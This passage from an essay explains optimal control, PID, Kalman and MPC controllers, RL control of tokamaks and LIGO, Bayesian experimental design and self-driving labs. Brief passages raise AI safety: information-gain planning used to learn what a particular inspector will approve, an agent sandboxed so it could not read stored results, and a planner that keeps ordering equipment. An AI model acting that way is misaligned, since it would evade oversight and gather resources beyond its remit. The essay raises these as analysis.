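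Todorov also converted an ordinary machine-repair problem, with 100 levels of wear, into this form. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the true optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same correspondence in the other direction, treating the Schrödinger equation as a decision problem of Todorov's kind. The correspondence works only without a discount factor, because discounting makes the equations nonlinear again.

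In 1931, Schrödinger posed a problem close to control theory. As *Stochastic control liaisons* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2020) describes it, someone observes a cloud of randomly moving particles twice, and the second distribution is very unlikely given the first. Schrödinger asked what the particles most probably did in between.

In a very small version, half the particles start in a left-hand box and half in a right-hand box, and each has a probability of 0.2 of changing boxes. We would expect an even split afterwards, but 80% turn up on the left. The most probable explanation is that about 63% of the particles on the right crossed over, while only 3% or 4% of those on the left did. These rates, called a Schrödinger bridge, are also the smallest change from the natural rates, in Todorov's sense, that would produce the observed split. The most probable account of what happened is therefore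 also the way to steer the particles with the least effort. Chen and colleagues warn that dynamic programming is unsuitable for computing a bridge, because the problem fixes the whole final distribution. The usual method adjusts the two ends alternately until both fit.

Developers of image generators use this mathematics too. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to them. According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), a standard model keeps the noising process fixed, while a bridge method looks for the best process connecting pictures and noise. Tang (2026), in *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling*, derives such models from stochastic optimal control. The "controller" here steers a set of numbers that becomes a picture, so a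 program can run this mathematics at every step without pursuing anything in the outside world.

### Where the likeness ends

Despite its name, the principle of least action requires only that the action be stationary. Sussmann and Willems note that the Euler-Lagrange equation guarantees no more than this. A weight hanging motionless on a spring obeys the laws of motion, yet over any period longer than half an oscillation, a slight wobble that starts and ends at the rest position would have a lower action. A controller designed only to follow a stationary path could follow one that is easy to improve on. The worked problem avoided this because x² and u² enter its cost with the same sign, whereas mechanics subtracts the spring's energy from the energy of motion.

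Mechanics does not involve choosing a path. The ball on the hill follows the same law at speeds of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and only someone who cares about the total cost has a reason to prefer 1. A physicist usually knows the position and momentum at the start and works forwards. In control, the state is known at the start but the condition on the costate usually applies at the end, a difference that *Optimal control of a qubit in an optical cavity* (2014) points out. Someone therefore has to find the initial costate that satisfies the end condition.

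*Hamiltonization of Nonholonomic Systems and the Inverse Problem* (2008) reports that the correspondence also fails for physical motion under nonholonomic constraints, which restrict how a body can move but not where it can eventually get to. The usual example is a wheel that rolls without slipping. The optimal way to steer it between two places generally differs from the way it would roll by itself.

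The largest difference between control and mechanics is the role of information. A controller can respond only to what its instruments show, while a planet's motion depends on where the planet is, regardless of what anyone knows. Statistical mechanics describes uncertain states with probabilities, but nothing in an ordinary gas measures the particles and acts on the result. Chen and colleagues call the information available to the controller "a crucial aspect of the problem", but then mostly assume that the controller sees the full state. Kappen's spider also always knows where it is, although it is unsteady.

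### What a reader of physics could work out

A capable reader who knew mechanics could probably get from Hamilton's equations to the maximum principle in a few steps, by keeping the velocity as a separate variable, letting it affect the state through general dynamics, putting limits on it and requiring a maximum. Sussmann and Willems, writing with hindsight, think mathematicians could have found the central condition soon after Hamilton, but the full principle took more than a century. Pesch's *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle* shows how close Constantin Carathéodory came to it, and to Bellman's equation, from the classical theory. American and Soviet researchers then developed the modern theory during the Cold War, when information travelled less easily between them, as Pesch and Plail note in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*.

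A system trained on current physics papers would not even have to repeat these steps. *The Geometry of Quantum Complexity in Open Systems* (2026) states the maximum principle and uses it as a tool of theoretical physics. *Noise equals control* (2025) recovers equations for random processes both from the maximum principle and from path integrals. Path-integral control and Schrödinger bridges are also close to what a statistical physicist already knows.

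Other parts of the theory are further from mechanics. Discounting has no obvious source there. Experimental physicists use Bayes' rule routinely, so a system that had learned their work could calculate a belief state. But it would need a further idea to replace the state in Bellman's equation with that belief, and then to recognize that an action may be worth taking solely for the information it provides.

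## Feedback control in engineering and laboratory work

The rule u = −x, which solved the control problem in the previous section, is an example of feedback. The controller measures how far the system is from its target and bases its correction on that measurement. Most controllers in factories and laboratories do the same, though engineers rarely solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation to design them. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) calls feedback the most prominent control scheme in continuous industrial processes, and gives the example of adjusting pumps and valves according to the water levels in a set of tanks.

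*Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Of the 66 members who replied, 91% thought PID control had a high impact in practice, 64% thought the same of estimation and filtering, which includes the Kalman filter, and 62% of model predictive control.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Typical failure |
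|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | A target, a measurement and three gains | The next actuator setting | Oscillation, if the gains are too high for the delay in the loop |
| Kalman filter | The last estimate, a model, a new measurement and the likely size of the errors in each | An estimate of the state and its uncertainty | Overconfidence, so that the filter ignores good measurements |
| Model predictive control | An estimate of the state, a model, a cost and a set of limits | A short plan, of which the controller applies only the first step | A plan that suits the model but not the plant |

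### How the three methods work

A PID controller adds up three corrections. If e is the error, meaning the target minus the measurement, the controller's output is

u = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of e over time) + K₃ × (the rate of change of e)

The terms are called proportional, integral and derivative, and the K's are the gains. Suppose an incubator should stay at 37°C in a room at 20°C and loses 2 watts for each degree of difference. It needs 34 watts of heating. A proportional controller with a gain of 10 watts per degree settles at about 34.2°C, because it supplies heat only while there is an error. A gain of 100 raises this to 36.7°C. The integral term removes the rest of the error, since it keeps growing until it supplies all 34 watts. The derivative term reduces overshoot but amplifies noise from the thermometer.

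High gains are risky when measurements arrive late. Suppose a controller corrects the full measured error every minute. With current measurements, the error is gone after a minute. But if each measurement is a minute old, the error repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, and with a higher gain the swings grow.

Often no instrument measures the state directly, or the one that does is noisy. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, calculates the belief state in such cases for systems with linear dynamics and bell-shaped errors. An average and a variance are enough to describe such a belief about one quantity. Suppose the filter estimates that a descending rocket is at 1,000 metres, with a variance of 9. In the predict step, the filter uses its model to lower the estimate to 950 metres and adds 7 to the variance to allow for gusts, raising it to 16. An altimeter whose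 error has a variance of 4 then reads 960 metres. In the correct step, the filter moves its estimate 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, of the way towards the reading. The new estimate is 958 metres, with a variance of 3.2.

Engineers have to supply those variances. If they set the variance for gusts to zero, the variance of the filter's estimate shrinks with each reading and the fraction approaches zero. The estimate then follows the model even when wind has blown the rocket off the predicted path.

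Model predictive control, or MPC, plans over a short window, applies the first input, measures again and makes a new plan. Suppose the water level in a tank should stay at 4 metres, and the tank overflows at 5. The inflow raises the level by 0.5 metres an hour, and the valve can lower it by at most 1 metre an hour. In an hour, a surge will raise the inflow to 1.6 metres an hour for two hours. If the planning window covers the surge, the controller can open the valve fully now. The level then falls to 3.5 metres before the surge and peaks at 4.7 at the end of it. With a one-hour window, the controller holds the level at 4 metres until the surge arrives, and the tank overflows.

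The forecast in this example was correct, but *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) lists practical problems, including mismatches between model and plant, noisy sensors and slow actuators. Models learned from data have a further problem, which *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) calls exploitation. Because the optimiser searches for inputs with the best predicted result, it can choose inputs whose results the model overestimates. One remedy is to keep the plant in conditions where the model is fairly certain.

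### Rockets, factories and instruments

The first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 has to reach zero speed at zero altitude. If it is still descending when it reaches the ground, it crashes, and if it stops too high, it starts to climb again. *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (Blackmore) explains that at least 99% of the possible landing points must lie within the landing zone, which requires a precision of about 10 metres on a drone ship and 30 metres on land. During the last burn, the onboard computer must find a path to the target in a fraction of a second. The rocket crashes if the computer finds no feasible path in time, and it may run out of propellant if the path is wasteful. Engineers could solve the vertical problem by the 1960s, but the three-dimensional version needed newer methods based on convex optimisation, which applies to problems where any locally best solution is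 also the best overall. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) also lists the landings of the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance among the uses of such methods.

Model predictive control (MPC) came from industry rather than academic theory. Samad and colleagues cite a count of several thousand MPC applications by 2003, most of them in refineries and chemical plants. They note that passenger aircraft still fly with PID loops, partly because certifying anything newer takes so long. They also write that the sensors, motors and materials in a robot arm would be useless without the control algorithm.

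Some scientific instruments cannot produce data without feedback. An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip on the end of a flexible arm across a surface. A laser measures how far the arm bends, and a controller, usually PID, raises or lowers the sample to keep the bend constant. The record of those corrections typically serves as the estimate of the surface (Abramovitch, Andersson and colleagues, 2007, *A Tutorial on the Mechanisms, Dynamics, and Control of Atomic Force Microscopes*). Users therefore have to understand the controller to tell a real bump from an artefact.

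Feedback also limits the microscope's speed. According to a 2019 report from the IEEE Control Systems Society, one image of a living cell takes more than a minute, but some of the processes that biologists want to watch take seconds. The report attributes most of the obstacles to higher speed to feedback control. *Semi-Automatic Tuning of PID Gains for Atomic Force Microscopes* (Abramovitch, Hoen and Workman) reports that operators usually tune the gains by hand and keep the loop slow enough to avoid the resonance of the part that moves the sample. The paper shows that choosing the gains from a model of that part allows considerably faster control.

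LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves, detects changes of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres in the distance between mirrors 4 kilometres apart. Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, write that LIGO relies on thousands of control systems. Measurement is impossible if the mirrors swing because control is too weak, but control that is too strong amplifies vibrations and drowns out the signal at some frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* notes that every loop that stabilises the detector also adds noise.

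Google DeepMind and LIGO's scientists used reinforcement learning on the most difficult of these loops. They trained a controller in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping noise out of the frequencies at which astronomers observe. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller cut control noise at the Livingston observatory by a factor of more than 30 between 10 and 30 hertz, and by up to 100 in parts of that band. Extrapolating from this one loop, Tracey and Buchli expect that treating all the mirror loops this way could let astronomers detect hundreds more events a year.

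### Holding a fusion plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, in the hope of producing energy from nuclear fusion. Engineers traditionally control the plasma's shape by calculating the currents in the magnetic coils in advance and then adding several PID controllers that must not interfere with one another. This works well, but every new plasma shape takes a lot of engineering.

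Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced that arrangement with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. They described the desired plasma in a reward function, trained the network in a physics simulator and ran it on the machine without further adjustment. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. During training, a second network estimated future reward, using a memory that helped it infer the plasma's hidden state from the sensors. The network that ran on the machine was smaller and had no memory, because it had to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

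In the basic test, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the shape within 2 centimetres. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In other runs, the controller produced elongated plasmas, the "snowflake" shape that spreads out the exhaust, and two plasmas in the vessel at once. It sustained the two plasmas for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have done this too, but with a great deal of work.

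When the only goal was to hold the plasma's position and current, the network made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. A conventional controller still started each plasma. Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets. An integral term corrects such offsets by adding up past errors, which a network without memory cannot do. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving the network a memory.

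Fusion researchers have since extended the approach to larger machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to high-performance plasmas in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, using the NSFsim simulator for training. Two papers from August 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*, apply reinforcement learning to controlling EXL-50U, a Chinese machine. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, from October 2026, also cites work on EAST and HL-3 in China and KSTAR in South Korea.

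Conventional control remains the standard of comparison. *Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated task modelled on the British tokamak MAST-U, in which a controller adjusts 12 coil voltages every half millisecond. The harder of its two baselines follows the design of MAST-U's own control system, including a separate proportional-derivative loop for vertical position. Success in this task would show only that a controller works in the simulator.

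A science system with no knowledge of control would have large gaps if it were meant for experimental physics or engineering. It could not design a landing system, work out why a chemical reactor oscillates, speed up an atomic force microscope or reduce LIGO's control noise. It would also struggle to interpret some measurements. It could still prove theorems, predict the shapes of proteins and operate instruments whose makers had already tuned the controllers.

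### What a controller needs to know

To choose the incubator's gains, an engineer needs facts about the incubator that the theory does not contain. The standard way to find them is system identification, which means changing the input, recording what happens and fitting a model. If raising the heater from 34 to 44 watts makes the temperature settle 5 degrees higher, the incubator loses 2 more watts for each degree it warms. The same test shows how quickly the incubator responds. In the survey that Samad and colleagues report, 65% of members said that system identification had a high impact, slightly more than said so of MPC. Samad and colleagues add that flight engineers can start from the equations of motion, but process engineers mostly have to build their models from data. Abramovitch judges from experience, in *A Tale of Three Actuators*, that understanding the system often matters far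 more than choosing between two optimisation algorithms.

System identification is itself a general method, so knowing control theory includes knowing how to find the missing facts. But finding them still requires changing the plant's inputs and measuring the results, and reading more theory cannot replace that access.

Several theorems concern what a controller must contain. The most solid for engineering purposes is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, under suitable conditions, a controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For a constant disturbance, such as the incubator's steady loss of heat, the integral term is that copy, because it keeps supplying a constant output when the error is zero. To cancel a 50-hertz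 hum, the controller needs a part that keeps oscillating at 50 hertz. The required model can therefore be very small, and the incubator's controller contains no information about why the room is cold.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a broader claim in 1970: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem proves less than that. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) gives a precise version, in which the simplest optimal regulator must be a simplified image of the system. A regulator is optimal in this sense if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible, so a heater that always holds the wrong temperature would be optimal. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state.

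*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. The regulator could take the same action in every state, and few people would call that a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends a different version of the claim, that an outside observer can interpret any system that regulates something successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, so this version gives little reason to expect a detailed world model inside a controller.

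Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance.

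Such an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Suppose that an action succeeds with some unknown probability, and an observer lets the agent pick between two goals: more than k successes in 100 tries, or k or fewer. A competent agent picks the first when k is small and the second when k is large. If it switches at around 30, the probability is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues use choices of this kind to recover the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

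√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. If δ rises to 0.5, the limit for n = 101 is still only 0.09. Longer goals therefore require an accurate model even from an agent that often fails. The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle longer goals.

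For short-sighted agents, where n is 1, the theorem's formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove that this is not a weakness of their method. An agent can behave perfectly on goals that the next step must achieve without its choices revealing any transition probability, even roughly, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed. This gives some support to Hubinger's suggestion of permitting only myopic optimisation, since a system with no goals beyond the next step does not need a predictive model of its environment, although it might still learn one.

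The result shows only that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The policy may also contain little information about rare transitions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the theorem to establish that general-purpose agents need world models, but the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, which real agents rarely do. Richens and colleagues list this as a limitation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem does not apply to a PID controller with one job, because the controller does not have to handle a range of goals.

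An agent that handles many long goals must have got its transition probabilities from a source such as data, experience or a designer. The theorem therefore supports the view that planning theory has little effect until something supplies a world model. But it also suggests that training an agent on enough varied goals will produce the model, even if nobody intends to build one.

### General methods and narrow controllers

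One reply to worries about control theory is that the controllers it produces are narrow. Samad and colleagues describe a controller for a chemical reactor as tailored to that reactor. The TCV network cannot land a rocket, and its weights do not encode the general theory of optimal control. The IEEE Control Systems Society similarly calls the fundamentals of control "universal" but says their impact depends on combining them with considerations specific to each application.

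This is a good argument for letting a science system use finished controllers, but a much weaker one about a system that has to design them. Plants also change after engineers have certified a controller. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) notes that even well-designed MPC can lose performance after unexpected changes, and that someone may have to fit a new model or retune the controller. A system that could only run the old controller could not do either.

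The fusion and LIGO projects show how general the design method is. Buchli, Tracey, Degrave and several of their colleagues worked on both. They had to train a new controller for LIGO's mirrors, with a different simulator and different rewards, but they could reuse what they knew about reinforcement learning. An AI system doing their job would need the same general knowledge.

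## Choosing experiments in automated science

Engineers use system identification to find the missing facts about a plant. Like most laboratory science, it is a series of experiments that someone has to choose. An experiment's only value may be what it reveals, and sequential decision theory can handle such actions once we can quantify how much a scientist should expect to learn from each one.

### Measuring what an experiment reveals

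The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a number in 1956. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, intended it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It uses Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, and sixteen amount to 4. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, defines the expected information gain of an experiment d as the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

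EIG(d) = H(belief now) − Σ P(y | d) × H(belief after result y)

where H is entropy and the sum runs over the possible results y.

Suppose an alloy becomes superconducting (loses all electrical resistance) below some temperature between 0 and 16 kelvin, and each of the 16 one-kelvin intervals is equally likely to contain that temperature. A test cools the alloy to a chosen temperature and shows without error whether it superconducts there. A test at 8 kelvin leaves eight intervals whatever the result, so it yields 1 bit of information. A test at 1 kelvin identifies the interval with probability 1/16 and otherwise leaves 15, so it yields about 0.34 bits on average.

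The scientist starts with a prior (the belief before the test), runs the experiment with the largest expected gain, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the result into a posterior (the belief after it). The posterior becomes the prior for the next choice. If the transition is at 5.5 kelvin, the scientist tests at 8, 4, 6 and 5 kelvin. Halving always takes four tests, while scanning upwards from 1 kelvin takes about eight on average and up to 15.

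If each test gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, the test at 8 kelvin yields only 0.53 bits. If its result favours the lower half, that half now has 90% of the probability. A test at 4 kelvin would then yield another 0.53 bits, while repeating the test at 8 kelvin would yield only 0.21. Each test should therefore split the probability evenly, rather than the temperature range.

According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), the scientist has to supply a prior and a simulator that gives the probability of each result. The simulator here is based on the assumption that the alloy superconducts at every temperature below the transition. A few materials stop superconducting when cooled further, and with one of those, halving could end in the wrong interval with no sign of the error.

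### Planning several experiments ahead

A scientist who halves the range each time chooses each test as if it were the last. *PASOA* (2024) calls this greedy or myopic. It does no harm in the example so far, but it does if the scientist can only cool the alloy, because warming it up again would crack it. After a first test at 8 kelvin, there is an even chance that the transition was higher up, in which case the scientist can no longer find out where. Greedy tests at 8, 4, 2 and 1 kelvin yield about 1.9 bits on average. Starting at 15 kelvin and cooling by one kelvin at a time yields only 0.34 bits at the first test, but the full 4 bits by the end. If only two tests are allowed, it is best to start at 10 or 11 kelvin.

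Choosing a series of experiments is formally a POMDP, as *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The transition temperature is the hidden part of the state, the tests are the actions, and their results are the observations. The scientist's belief can replace the hidden state, as the gardener's belief about the roots did. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) adds a physical state for anything else that affects later experiments, such as how cold the alloy already is. Bellman's equation then applies, with information as the reward.

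Solving that equation exactly is rarely practical. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) instead trains a neural network to pick experiments that maximise the information from the whole series. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) adds the option of ending the series early. That option matters only if someone sets a penalty for running experiments. Expected information gain is never negative, so without a penalty, stopping early is never expected to be better than continuing.

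In one respect, these problems are easier than most POMDPs, because testing the alloy changes what the scientist believes but not the transition temperature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) also points out that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, unlike opponents in business or war.

### Looking for the best result

In active learning, a program chooses which data to collect next so that its model improves quickly. One way is to choose the data with the highest expected information gain. Bayesian optimisation instead looks for the input that gives the best output, such as the recipe with the highest yield. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. A formula called an acquisition function then scores the recipes, the laboratory makes the one with the top score, and the program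 refits the model.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far (say, a 70% yield), counting any shortfall as zero.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 point | 2.0 points |
| B | 68% | 10 points | 3.1 points |
| C | 40% | 15 points | 0.1 points |

Bayesian optimisation picks B, although A has the higher predicted yield, because B's yield could turn out to be much higher than 70%. A program designed to model all the yields accurately would test C, whose yield is the most uncertain. Upper confidence bounds and posterior sampling are other ways to balance predicted yield against uncertainty. Expected improvement is also a one-step rule, since it ignores how a result might help with later choices.

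### From the robot scientist to the A-Lab

A robot was running the whole experimental cycle by 2004. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes how it worked out which yeast genes control which steps in making certain amino acids. The robot grew strains that each lacked one gene, with various nutrients added, and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. It then chose the next experiment to minimise the expected cost of finishing the task. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* counts 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days. The robot had at most five rounds, or about ten days.

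This strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and King and colleagues found it competitive with human performance. Nutrient prices probably explain much of the hundredfold difference, because the most expensive nutrient cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest and appeared in one in five of the possible combinations. Biologists already knew what the genes did, so the experiment was only a test of the method.

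King regards this robot, Adam, as the ancestor of "AI scientists" that form their own hypotheses. He traces the basic design of self-driving laboratories to Adam's successor, Eve, which screened drugs. These laboratories choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a defined domain.

The best-known self-driving laboratory is probably the A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) reports that it made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes proposed the successful recipe for 30 of them. When a model's recipe failed, an active-learning program planned new ones using the results and calculated reaction energies. This improved the yield of nine targets, including the other six successes,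 which the earlier recipes had not produced at all.

The original paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none was new. They thought two thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions. They also judged the automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

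In their *Author Correction* (January 2026, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University), Szymanski and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After checking the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so many of the 36 could still be known materials. The dispute also matters for planning because the A-Lab's program chose new recipes based on the yield the automated analysis reported. If the analysis misidentified a product, the program would choose its next recipes based on that mistake.

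### How much the choosing helps

To measure what a planning method contributes, researchers have to run a second campaign that chooses experiments differently. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found that only 40% of 111 studies made this comparison. In the median comparison, the other method needed six times as many experiments to reach the same result, and the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100. The other method was most often random sampling, and many studies replayed tables of old results instead of running new experiments. Laboratories may also be more willing to publish favorable comparisons, so the typical advantage could be less than sixfold.

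One study that Adesiji and colleagues review compared a Bayesian optimisation program with 50 expert chemists on the same reaction. The chemists' knowledge helped them get 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program had gathered enough data to be ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

A misleading model can remove the advantage over choosing experiments by chance. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) replayed public data in a study intended for microfluidics, the handling of tiny volumes of liquid. When the model was informative, one search method reached its target in 2.5 measurements on average, compared with 5.7 by chance. On laboratory data where the model's initial assumptions were misleading, the methods needed 3.2 to 3.5 measurements, compared with 3.2 by chance.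 *ATLAS* (2026) cites cases in which unbiased experiments beat active learning because a wrong model had led the program to sample too narrowly.

Some laboratories now let a language model choose the experiments. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix three dyes and water until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target. Bayesian optimisation matched two targets after 21 and 34 mixtures and failed to match the third within 48. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Each method was run only once per target, and Bayesian optimisation began choosing mixtures only after 12 random ones, by which point the agent had already matched two of the targets.

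Qin and colleagues described the dye-mixing problem to the agent only in terms of inputs x and outputs y, so that it could not rely on knowledge of colour. The agent began with equal volumes of all four liquids, then tried each one alone, fitted several kinds of curve and refined its best guess. When it attributed the remaining error to noise, it repeated similar mixtures. This is some evidence that a general-purpose model has a transferable skill at choosing experiments. However, some of the curves it tried are standard in biochemistry, so it did not start from planning theory alone.

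OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins without living cells. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments over six months. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%, compared with the best earlier results. These figures don't measure how much GPT-5's choices contributed, since the same number of experiments chosen at random or by people might also have beaten the earlier results.

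### Who sets the limits

All of these laboratories run planning loops, so a domain-restricted system that ran its own experiments would also contain a planning loop, not just knowledge of the theory. In each case, though, people decided the program's possible actions and its goals.

| System | What it could choose | What people told it to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot scientist | One of 8 yeast strains, with one or two of 9 nutrients | Finding the right gene functions at the lowest cost |
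| A-Lab | Starting powders and heating temperatures | A product that is more than half the target compound |
| Dye-mixing agent | Four volumes adding up to 250 microlitres | Matching the target's absorbance at three wavelengths |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Protein-making experiments that passed an automatic check | Cheaper protein |

A wider choice of actions can simply make a system better at chemistry. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failed syntheses. The usual remedies are to regrind the product and to heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the program could not choose these. When Szymanski and colleagues carried out these steps by hand, they made two more of the target materials.

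Lindley's measure does not rule out actions that would cause trouble. Qin and colleagues ran their agent's code in a sandbox, partly because the results of earlier campaigns were in the same code repository. Reading those files would have scored well on Lindley's measure because the information gain would have been large, and it would have used no dye. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for self-driving laboratories that subtracts cost and risk, but someone still has to estimate the risk of each action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a few laboratory demonstrations cannot show how common rare hazards are.

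Expected information gain can also be used to choose experiments whatever the subject. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) calls it the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences. *ATLAS* chooses sequences of rewards to find out how a simulated learner makes decisions. With a good enough model of people, the same calculation could pick the questions that best reveal what a particular inspector will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to leave out human models would block this use but still allow the calculation to be used for alloys.

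People also set the length of these campaigns, such as five rounds for the robot scientist and 48 mixtures for the dye-mixing agent. The question about the alloy is fully answered after 4 bits, but more time, instruments and money would always help to find which material superconducts at the highest temperature. If a system could order equipment without penalty, a planner that looks several steps ahead would have a reason to keep ordering it. This is a small version of the convergent instrumental goals that worried Hubinger, arising from a purely scientific objective.

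## Exploration when actions change the world

Cooling the alloy showed the scientist its transition temperature but did not change it. Many other experiments change the explorer's situation or the thing being studied. A robot that goes through a door to see what is behind it ends up in another room, and a chemist who heats the only sample to find its melting point may destroy it. Exploration theory covers these cases, where one action can earn a reward, reveal something and change what the explorer can do next.

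Exploration is probably the most general part of sequential decision theory. Dynamic programming starts from known transition probabilities, and control engineers usually start from a model of the plant. Exploration methods are for learners that have neither and must find out what they need to know while losing as little reward as possible.

### Choosing between unknown payoffs

The simplest exploration problems are multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. Each action has an unknown average reward, and no action affects what is available later. Suppose a chemist has two catalysts. The first has worked in 6 of 10 runs and the second in 1 of 2. If the chemist always uses the one with the better record, they may never try the second again, even though it could easily be better.

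An upper confidence bound deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. A common version gives each option the score

average payoff so far + √(2 × ln(t) / n)

where t is the total number of runs and n is the number of runs with this option. The catalysts score about 1.30 and 2.08, so the chemist should try the second. Its bonus then shrinks. The rule is an example of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", and the selection step in Monte Carlo tree search works in a similar way.

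Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The chemist keeps a belief about each catalyst's success rate, draws one possible rate from each belief, and uses the catalyst with the higher draw. If the chemist began by considering all rates equally likely, the second catalyst now has a 38% chance of being chosen.

Theorists judge such methods by their regret, which is how much less reward they earn while learning than the best policy would. If the true success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a chemist who picks at random loses an average of 100 successes in 1,000 runs, and 100,000 in a million. A good bandit method's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, so it only about doubles between a thousand runs and a million.

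### The combination lock

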